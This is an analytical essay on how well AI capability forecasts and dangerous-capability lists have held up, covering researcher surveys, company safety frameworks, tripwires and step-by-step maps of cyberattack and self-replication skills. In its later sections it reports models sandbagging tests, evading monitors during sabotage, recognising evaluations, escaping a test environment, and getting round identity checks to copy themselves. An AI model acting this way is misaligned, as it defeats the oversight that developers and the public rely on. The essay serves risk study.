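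In 2013, Frey and Osborne found that jobs that paid badly and needed little education were most at risk. A later study by the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI, described in The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn't Coming for Everyone's Job After All*, found that white-collar professionals were most at risk, rather than lower-skilled workers. The later study is also a forecast, so it can't prove the earlier one wrong, but they can't both be right about which workers will be affected first.

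In the reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also offered a simpler rule, quoted in Fortune (2023), that AI does best where "we know what we want to optimize for", such as the score in a video game. Frey told the magazine that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". These two ideas conflict for mathematics. Finding a new proof takes originality, so the creativity bottleneck implies that AI would master it late. But a proof is either valid or not, which gives developers a definite goal to train for, so the rule about known goals correctly predicted that AI would master it early.

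### The milestones of 2016

Surveys of AI researchers are easier to score, because they attach dates to specific tasks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The survey covered when 32 milestones would become feasible, and between 24 and 52 people answered for each. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

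Levermore (2023) checked which milestones AI developers had publicly reached by February 2023. The table gives a selection, in the order the researchers expected.

| Milestone | Median forecast, in years from 2016 | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 3.0 | no |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 | no |
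| Answer factual questions using the internet | 7.2 | yes |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | no |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 10.2 | yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 11.6 | yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | no |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 43.4 | no |

As a group, the dates were good. Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and he counted ten. He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and the researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.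 Changing all the dates by the same factor keeps the milestones in the same order, so this comparison tests the dates separately from the order.

To test whether the researchers had the order right, Levermore kept the same set of forecasts but shuffled them among the milestones. The score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would move fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. With his outcomes and rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and at least one shuffle in twenty scores as well as the researchers' forecasts did.

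Comparing milestones in pairs gives a similar picture. Ten reached and 22 unreached milestones make 220 pairs. Going by the rounded medians in Levermore's table, the researchers had expected the reached milestone sooner in 105 pairs and later in 57, and had given both the same date in 58. If a tie counts as half, they got

(105 + 58/2) / 220 = 61%

of the order right. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few milestones it would reach 61% or more about 15% of the time. The researchers probably knew something about the order, but not much.

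Levermore found that text and programming had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Some of his verdicts were judgement calls. Angry Birds may also be a poor test of ability, because the question was about what was feasible, and a laboratory that could have mastered the game may not have tried.

The survey also shows that people can disagree widely about dates while agreeing on an order. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Yet both groups expected machines to replace truck drivers and shop assistants first, surgeons decades later and AI researchers last. Their agreement is weak evidence that the order is right, because Erdil's order puts AI research near the front and surgery near the back.

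### A theorem expected in 2054

The forecast dates were furthest off for the mathematical milestones. Proving publishable theorems had the latest median date of all 32 milestones, about 2060, and the full description also required AI to choose which theorems to prove. Later surveys gave earlier dates for some other milestones. Horowitz (2022) reports in *Forecasting AI Progress* that by late 2019 researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had in 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, whose combined forecasts gave several milestones, including building a payment-processing website without help, at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028.

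AI Impacts collected answers for the next survey in the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent in December 2024 still expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000.

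AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026. This took less than two years, compared with a forecast of thirty. A week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a declaration about what AI companies were doing to their discipline (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred further problems.

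Specialists were as surprised as the survey would suggest. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that he had thought one result "complete science fiction". Another contributor, Roman Sauer, found a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. His example suggests one reason why the forecasts failed. Some breakthroughs only require someone who knows an existing technique to try it in an unlikely place, and AI models have been trained on far more mathematics than any person has read.

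Todd made the same mistake, giving AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He also underestimated how fast most benchmark scores would rise.

The researchers of 2016 may also have put mathematics in the wrong order, depending on which skill it is compared with. They expected AI to match humans in the Putnam contest about ten years before it proved publishable theorems. They probably had that order right, since contest problems are much easier than the ones AI solved in 2026, but the gap was far shorter than they expected. They also expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker 38 years before AI proved such theorems. No robot had done so by February 2023. They were wrong about that gap by more than thirty years, and also about the order unless a robot has succeeded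 since.

### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed mapping which AI abilities depend on which others. Such a map gives reasons why one ability should come before another, which dates and rankings do not. A "canary" is an ability that many others depend on, so progress on it warns of more to come. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners once took underground because the birds fell ill from bad air before people did.

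In this method, researchers ask experts which milestones lead to some important event. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones, where an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows more progress on B. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only route to something important.

To illustrate it, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts described what prevented machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. Each limitation became a milestone, such as causal reasoning, common sense or continual learning. They then drew the arrows themselves, without the group of experts that the method calls for, so the graph is a sketch rather than a fair trial. It had three candidate canaries:

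- abstract representations that separate the parts of what a system observes, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory;
- flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and update it, which they thought would unlock continual learning, the reinterpretation of old data and reasoning by analogy;
- the ability to use concepts that can't be seen directly, such as number or intention, which they thought important for reasoning about causes.

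Flexible memory is the easiest to check, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on something close to it, and both got zero. As the graph would suggest, models that keep nothing between conversations also don't learn continually. But GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at reasoning about new problems. If that ability includes reasoning by analogy, then reasoning by analogy improved without its canary, flexible memory.

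A defender of the graph could reply that models do store and update information within a single conversation, and that this was enough, which would mean the milestone was reached years ago. The definition allows both readings, so neither result can refute the arrow from memory to analogy. The canary for abstract representations has a similar problem. Grammar and mathematics both improved greatly, as the canary implied they would, but there was no agreed measure of the representations themselves, so nobody could have seen the warning beforehand.

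Even a correct graph would only partly show the order in which abilities arrive. Grammar and mathematical reasoning both come after abstract representations, but no arrow shows which of the two comes first, and AI wrote grammatical English years before it solved open mathematical problems. The graph also doesn't show when each ability will arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the abilities a canary unlocks might follow it too quickly for anyone to prepare. They also wrote that only trying the method and tracking its predictions could show how accurate it is, but there seems to be no published trial of that kind.

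### Compared with a simple rule

A simpler alternative to these maps is the rule that AI will first match human skills that have plentiful data and answers that are easy to check. No one appears to have compared how accurately this rule and the maps predict progress on a list of tasks fixed in advance.

The milestones from 2016 allow a rough trial of a still cruder version, in which tasks that produce text, code, numbers or equations come before everything else. Fifteen of the 32 milestones fit that description. By February 2023 AI had reached seven of these and three of the other 17. Of the 220 pairs, the crude rule puts 98 in the right order, 24 in the wrong order and leaves 98 tied, which gives

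(98 + 98/2) / 220 = 67%.

The researchers' dates scored 61%. The comparison favors the rule, because it was chosen after the results were known and a few milestones could go in either group, so it doesn't show that the rule is better. But the rule only sorts tasks into two groups, and it did about as well as the researchers' separate forecasts for every milestone. Two of the eight written tasks still unreached in 2023 were the mathematical ones, which the rule puts early and the researchers put last.

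Ease of checking alone would have been a worse predictor. Game results are easy to check because games have scores, yet most of the game milestones were still unreached in 2023. Several of them limited how much a system could practise, for example to 20 minutes of an Atari game or to the number of Go games that a human champion has played. Without plentiful data, the rule would predict that these tasks come late. It doesn't explain StarCraft or Angry Birds, which had no such limit.

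Mathematics and software can't show whether Moravec's explanation or the simple rule is the better guide, because both predict that AI would match those skills early. Speech transcription is more informative. Hearing is an ancient skill, so Moravec's explanation implies that transcription should be hard to match, but recordings are abundant and transcripts are easy to check. AI had matched human transcription by 2023, as the simple rule would suggest. The predictions are reversed for running a large company, which is a recent skill with little data and no quick way to tell whether a decision was right. If AI matches the best executives before it matches the best plumbers, that would support Moravec's explanation, provided that somebody has written down beforehand what matching them would mean.

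## Lists of dangerous capabilities and what happened next

Most people who try to anticipate dangerous AI list abilities that could lead to disaster, without claiming that one will arrive before another. Two months after GPT-4 was released, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which contains a list that many later ones resemble. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption.

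### Nine abilities

The list has nine items.

1. Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, making good decisions once inside, and avoiding detection. It also covers planting subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant.
2. Deception: telling believable lies, predicting their effect, and keeping track of what to withhold.
3. Persuasion and manipulation: changing what people believe, even towards falsehoods, and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
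4. Political strategy: the planning and understanding of people that an actor needs to gain and use political influence.
5. Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons, helping to build new ones, or making discoveries that lead to novel ones.
6. Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles, even in unfamiliar settings.
7. AI development: building new AI systems, adapting existing ones for dangerous tasks, or making the people who do such work more productive.
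8. Situational awareness: telling whether one is being trained, tested or used, and knowing facts about oneself, such as which company runs the servers.
9. Self-proliferation: getting out of a local environment, earning money, buying computing power and running many other AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues mostly chose abilities that help someone gain influence or threaten security. A few, such as situational awareness, would instead help a misaligned system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) evade human oversight. They left out skills that help with nearly everything, such as browsing the internet, even though an attacker might need them. They included long-horizon planning, which is arguably just as general, since a builder needs it as much as a terrorist does, so the choice of what to include was partly a matter of judgement. They said the list was not exhaustive.

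The items also overlap. A system that funds its own spread with ransomware could count under cyber-offence too, and one that escapes by corrupting an engineer could also count under manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst scenarios to combine several abilities, and left the search for the most dangerous combinations to later research. Nine items can form 2⁹ − 9 − 1 = 502 combinations of two or more, which the list does not rank.

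When the paper came out, people were already looking for at least four of the nine abilities on its list. Testers had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation, and GPT-4 for hacking and the ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

### Into company rules and law

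OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, in December 2023. It initially tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy". A year later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) found that nearly every proposal fell into four similar domains, and that companies had not explained how they chose their thresholds.

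OpenAI did explain its choices in the next version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A danger now had to meet five criteria to be tracked. There had to be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure progress towards it, and a bad enough outcome, such as thousands of deaths. The harm also had to be one that people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Other dangers could become "research categories", which OpenAI studies without the same testing and safeguards.

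The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The table follows five of the nine items through these documents.

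| Item from 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | tracked | tracked | named |
| Weapons acquisition | tracked | tracked, with nuclear and radiological moved to research | named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | tracked | dropped | named |
| AI development | part of model autonomy | tracked | part of loss of control |
| Self-proliferation | part of model autonomy | research category | part of loss of control |

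Planning and deception survive in OpenAI's research categories under other names. Political strategy has no category in either version.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it did not meet the definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would rely on its usage rules and on investigating misuse. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI hadn't even made persuasion a research category. It also argued that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is bound to fail.

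The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped its own. OpenAI applied its five criteria, while Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capability that such a path requires. The companies reached opposite conclusions because both methods depend on a judgement about how much harm persuasion could cause.

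The second *International AI Safety Report* lists risks rather than abilities. Bengio and colleagues cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy. They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems.

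Some later work reuses the 2023 list almost unchanged. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including "dangerous capabilities". The definition they used repeats eight of the list's nine items and omits only planning. On average, the experts gave this risk a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody took extra precautions. They rated the eight abilities together, so their answers don't show which one they expected first. The people who write these lists also read one another's work, so the resemblance between lists isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI, for example, credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria.

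### How the nine items have fared

By December 2026 there was some evidence for all nine.

| Ability | Shown? | Roughly when | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | yes | 2026 | the top rating is the developer's own |
| Situational awareness | yes, for recognising tests | 2025 | how much models know about themselves |
| Long-horizon planning | yes, in digital work | 2025–2026 | whether it extends to other settings |
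| Deception | yes, when instructed | 2023–2026 | whether models would do it unasked |
| Weapons acquisition | partly | 2025 | whether advice leads to laboratory success |
| Persuasion and manipulation | partly | by early 2026 | whether experiments carry over to real life |
| AI development | partly | by 2026 | how much it speeds up research |
| Self-proliferation | partly | 2024–2025 | whether copying is enough |
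| Political strategy | only in a game | 2022 | whether a game counts |

The evidence for cyber-offence is the strongest. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had commercial reasons not to give its own product this rating, which makes the rating more believable. Outside OpenAI, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in research priorities drawn up after a meeting of safety experts in Singapore, report that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

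Situational awareness affects how far the other results can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues wrote that by February 2026 models were more often telling tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A low score on any other row might therefore mean that a model lacks the ability or that it recognised the test.

Deception has the longest record. In 2023 testers used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on an online jobs site. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which the model Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade monitoring in both of its tests, so they show what the model can do if it tries.

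Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. OpenAI rates Astra one level below Critical for biological and chemical risk, according to Notebookcheck. How much such help would matter in a laboratory is a separate question.

The evidence for AI persuasion comes from experiments in which AI-written content was as persuasive as content written by people. Matching an ordinary writer is a real ability, but it is far from being able to swing an election, and campaigns can already hire writers.

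AI companies use AI to automate much of their own safety and oversight work. This meets the least demanding part of the 2023 description of AI development, an assistant that makes developers more productive. An AI that built a new system from scratch would be much stronger evidence of the capability.

Whether an AI system counts as capable of self-proliferation depends on which part of the description people test. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper about testing AI agents, cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. But the 2023 description also includes earning money, renting computers and running other systems. The escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 matches the first part of the description, and the company had no monitoring running at the time, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face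 breach*.

Of the capabilities on the list, political strategy has the least supporting evidence. Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation board game, at a high level in 2022, but that was before the list existed. Real politics also differs from Diplomacy in having no fixed rules or agreed number of players.

None of the nine items looks like a false alarm, which is a better record than Mendeleev's, but his predictions were more specific. He gave an atomic weight for each element, while most of these items are so broad that a modest result counts as partial success. Models also improved at almost everything between 2023 and 2026, so a list of nine harmless skills, such as tutoring in chemistry or planning a wedding, would probably have done about as well. Shevlane and colleagues didn't predict the order in which the nine abilities would arrive, so the list can't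 be scored on which came first.

### Six tripwires

Karnofsky's proposal comes closer to a forecast. In December 2024 he described six "tripwires", abilities that should trigger strong precautions. He required, among other things, that each might emerge relatively soon. To judge this, he mostly considered skills that some people already have and that a remote worker could use through a computer. He also left out some abilities because another tripwire would give early warning of them. For instance, he used AI research as a proxy for autonomous research in many other fields.

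| Tripwire | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | not shown |
| Help a moderately resourced state to far more damaging chemical or biological weapons | not shown |
| Make professional persuasion far more cost-effective | not shown |
| Greatly improve a moderately resourced state's cyber operations | probably |
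| Greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws | yes |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | disputed |

Karnofsky's list has had one clear success and one probable one in two years. It scores lower than the 2023 list, although both cover much of the same ground. The difference is mainly in the wording. The 2023 list's "effective at shaping people's beliefs" is easy to satisfy, while Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire measures how many people change their vote or take some other action per dollar spent. His four remaining tripwires aren't misses yet, because he gave no deadline.

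Karnofsky gave reasons for taking all six tripwires seriously, but he didn't rank them by which would come first, and he gave no reason to expect cyberattacks before the others. Both cyber tripwires came first. A developer who had known that in 2024 could have put money into securing its test environments before paying for expensive biological studies.

### Harms that were not on the lists

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe two growing problems not named on the 2023 list. One is "nudification", using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. The other is harm to the mental health of people who talk to chatbots, including companion chatbots that offer friendship or romance. The particular worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, which can reinforce harmful beliefs.

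A defender of the list can answer that neither was in its scope. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the list to cover extreme harm, and they excluded "structural risks" that depend mainly on social, political and economic forces. They also required the harm to be large even relative to the scale of deployment. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If sycophancy seriously harmed one in 20,000 of them, it would harm at least 35,000 people, as many as some of the disasters the list was meant to prevent. But that would be only 0.005% of users, so the harm would not be large relative to the scale of deployment.

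OpenAI's criteria would exclude it for a different reason. Damage that builds up over months of conversation isn't immediate, and a company can reduce it by retraining the model. OpenAI does study how its models affect emotional well-being, but outside the Preparedness Framework.

This defence seems fair to the 2023 paper, which stated its limits openly. It is less reassuring for anyone who uses the list to decide what to test. A developer that tested only the listed dangers would not have checked whether children become dependent on its chatbot, and that dependence harms families whether or not it fits a definition.

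### Abilities, uses and tendencies

One could also argue that these harms are not new capabilities. A model that agrees with a user's delusion could usually have disagreed, so sycophancy is a tendency rather than an ability. Nudification requires an ability, but it is much the same one that lets a program change the clothes in a fashion photograph, so the danger comes from how people use it.

The opposing case is stronger for companion chatbots. Keeping a lonely person engaged for months takes conversational skill that the chatbots of 2015 did not have. If the person then gives up friends or medication, the model has got them to do something they otherwise wouldn't, which fits the 2023 description of manipulation. On this view, the ability was on the list, but people failed to imagine it working through affection instead of propaganda.

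Both points can be true, because a harm may need an ability, a tendency and an opportunity. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the tendency alone. They gave models tasks that either of two simulated tools could complete, and warned them that one tool would do harm. The safe tool then returned errors while the testers applied pressure, such as a shortage of time or money. The tools did the work, so a model needed no skill in hacking or biology to choose the harmful one.

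Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the testers gave the tool an innocent name but kept the warning about its consequences. Sehwag and colleagues also found that this tendency was largely unrelated to a model's general ability. If that holds more widely, neither capability maps nor trends in test scores will predict harms like sycophancy, even if they predict skills well.

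Astra's abilities and propensities moved in opposite directions. OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, but less likely to break safety and security restrictions. Companies have started to track abilities and propensities together. OpenAI's 2025 research categories include "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance in tests, which OpenAI defines as both an ability and a propensity.

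### What a list can do

The best argument for lists is that they prepare people to act. By April 2025, OpenAI had defined a Critical cyber ability, more than sixteen months before it decided that Astra had one. It therefore had a standard to test against and a rule that such a model needs safeguards during development as well as after release. In August 2026 it paused its largest training run, and it began monitoring its most capable models, which takes about 20% extra computation, Constantin reports. A general worry about powerful AI would probably not have led to such specific measures.

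Even so, OpenAI could not tell from the list when the danger would arrive. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, though it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

The reason is that a list has no variable for ordering its entries and no rule for telling whether it is complete. OpenAI can use its five criteria to decide whether a proposed danger deserves tracking, but someone has to propose it first. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, and concentrated on predefined categories instead.

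Lists also influence the evidence that people later use to judge them. Every major developer has dedicated tests for cyber and biological dangers, so signs of them are found early. Political strategy has hardly any tests, which may be why it has the weakest evidence of the nine. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable strengthens this effect, because an ability without a good test stays off the tracked list and so gets less of the work needed to develop a test.

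Huang and Bakos could estimate how many predicted planets their search should have found. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for AI abilities, but developers could at least publish how many hours they spent looking for each one. Finding no sign of political manipulation in ten hours would then count as weaker evidence than finding no sign of a new cyberattack in ten thousand.

A developer could also set aside part of its testing for abilities that no list mentions. OpenAI's first framework included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", and Stelling and colleagues say a good framework should include a commitment to this kind of open-ended testing. Such testing can find an unlisted ability sooner, but only once a model has it.

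## Breaking a dangerous act into the skills it requires

Most of the dangers on the 2023 list are whole acts, such as breaking into a network or acquiring a weapon. A prerequisite map divides each act into the steps needed to carry it out. Testers can measure how well a model does each step, and once it can do all but one, they know which step to watch. Of all capability maps, this kind gives the most direct information about which danger might come next.

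### Ten steps in a row

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. If a model completes each step with probability *s*, it completes the attack with probability *s*^10.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

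If each step succeeds 50% of the time, a tester who runs the whole attack 20 times will probably see no successes. At 70% per step, the tester will more likely than not still see none. As the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, the attack goes from rarely working to usually working. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to anyone who measures only the whole attack.

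The steps needn't be equally hard. If a model succeeds at each of nine steps 99% of the time but at the tenth only 10% of the time, it completes 9% of attacks. Making the first nine perfect would raise that to 10%, while improving the tenth to 90% would raise it to 82%.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Their paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On one test of simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at sizes below 13 billion parameters, then sharply higher at that size.

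Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of the jumps. A sum counted as right only if every digit was right, so each digit was a step in a chain like the one above. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the models improved smoothly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods that gave no partial credit.

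All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps in measured ability, but that doesn't make the jumps harmless. A model that can complete only nine of the ten steps in an attack can't carry it out alone, so the all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of danger. Partial credit is more useful for warning, because it can rise while the all-or-nothing score is still zero.

Partial-credit scores don't always rise early enough to give warning. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks on which models did no better than guessing, even with partial credit, until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. Extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models,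 and the researchers could sometimes use those results to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability without the extra training. A developer could try this with a dangerous task before a big training run, although a new generation of models may use far more than four times the computation of the last.

### Retries and shared causes

The tenth-power rule assumes one try at each step. With a second try, a step that works 80% of the time succeeds 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time, and all ten steps succeed in 66% of attempts instead of 11%. A third try raises the overall success rate to 92%.

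Retries help only if people can tell that a step has failed and can repeat it. A hacker often learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, though a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders, while a biologist may wait days for cells to grow. Two acts with the same number of steps, and the same success rate at each, could therefore become feasible years apart. This may partly explain why both of Karnofsky's cyber tripwires came before his biological ones. But that explanation comes after the fact, and nobody seems to have used it to predict the order.

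Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled people who complete each step 98% of the time, and half from clumsy people who complete it 62% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the chance of completing all ten steps is

(0.98^10 + 0.62^10) / 2 = 41%.

Multiplying the averages would give an estimate of 11%. Shared causes also make retries less useful, since a model that fails because it lacks some fact will probably fail the same way on its tenth try.

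### The stages of a cyberattack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind chose seven typical kinds of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had collected. The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most resources and where AI might reduce the resources they need.

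The time an attack takes is the sum of the time spent on each stage. In a 100-hour attack, an AI that halves a 60-hour stage saves 30 hours, while one that fully automates a five-hour stage saves only five. Most capability maps lack an independent variable for ordering skills, and the time each stage takes a human attacker is one such variable. But it ranks stages by how much attackers would gain from help, which may not match the order in which AI learns to do them, because a stage that takes people a long time may be hard for AI too.

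The team wrote 50 challenges covering different stages and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11.

| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malicious software | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information about a target | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting flaws | 1 of 16 |

A forecaster who expected AI to master these skills in the order of its scores would have put exploiting flaws last. About eighteen months later, OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for that skill. This doesn't prove the order was wrong, because Astra may have been just as good at the other skills, but it does show that a score of 6% was no reason to think the ability was far away.

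### The parts of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute similarly divided self-proliferation, a single item on the 2023 list, into four parts. Its test suite, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), covers obtaining resources such as money, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting the copy to run on other computers, and keeping it running there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models.

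The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when tested only on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy out model weights with simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but that self-replication might soon become possible if models improved in these weak areas or a person helped them.

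The scores are more generous than they look, because a task counted as solved if any of ten tries succeeded. If the tries are independent, a model needs a success rate of only 6.7% per try to have an even chance of solving a task, since

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 50%.

A model at that level on every part would almost never get through the whole chain in one go.

*RepliBench* comes close to meeting the fourth premise, because it identified the missing parts in advance. But a missing part stops a model only if the model can't get around it. For example, a model that breaks into someone else's servers doesn't have to pass an identity check to rent its own. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems took a similar route, though apparently not to run copies of themselves. If one route works 10% of the time and a second, independent route works 30%, the chance that at least one works is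 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. A map that shows only the first route would put the chance at 10%, which is far too low.

### A virology test that models passed early

Biology is the best test of prerequisite maps so far, because researchers have collected forecasts, test scores and laboratory results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Most of them expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

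The experts also thought this step mattered. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team. In effect, they saw expert troubleshooting as one of the last things a would-be attacker lacked. If they were right, a novice with o3 should have done much better in a laboratory than one without it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

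*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

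The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks using harmless materials. They got goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The scientists who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. Three of the tasks, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

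| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
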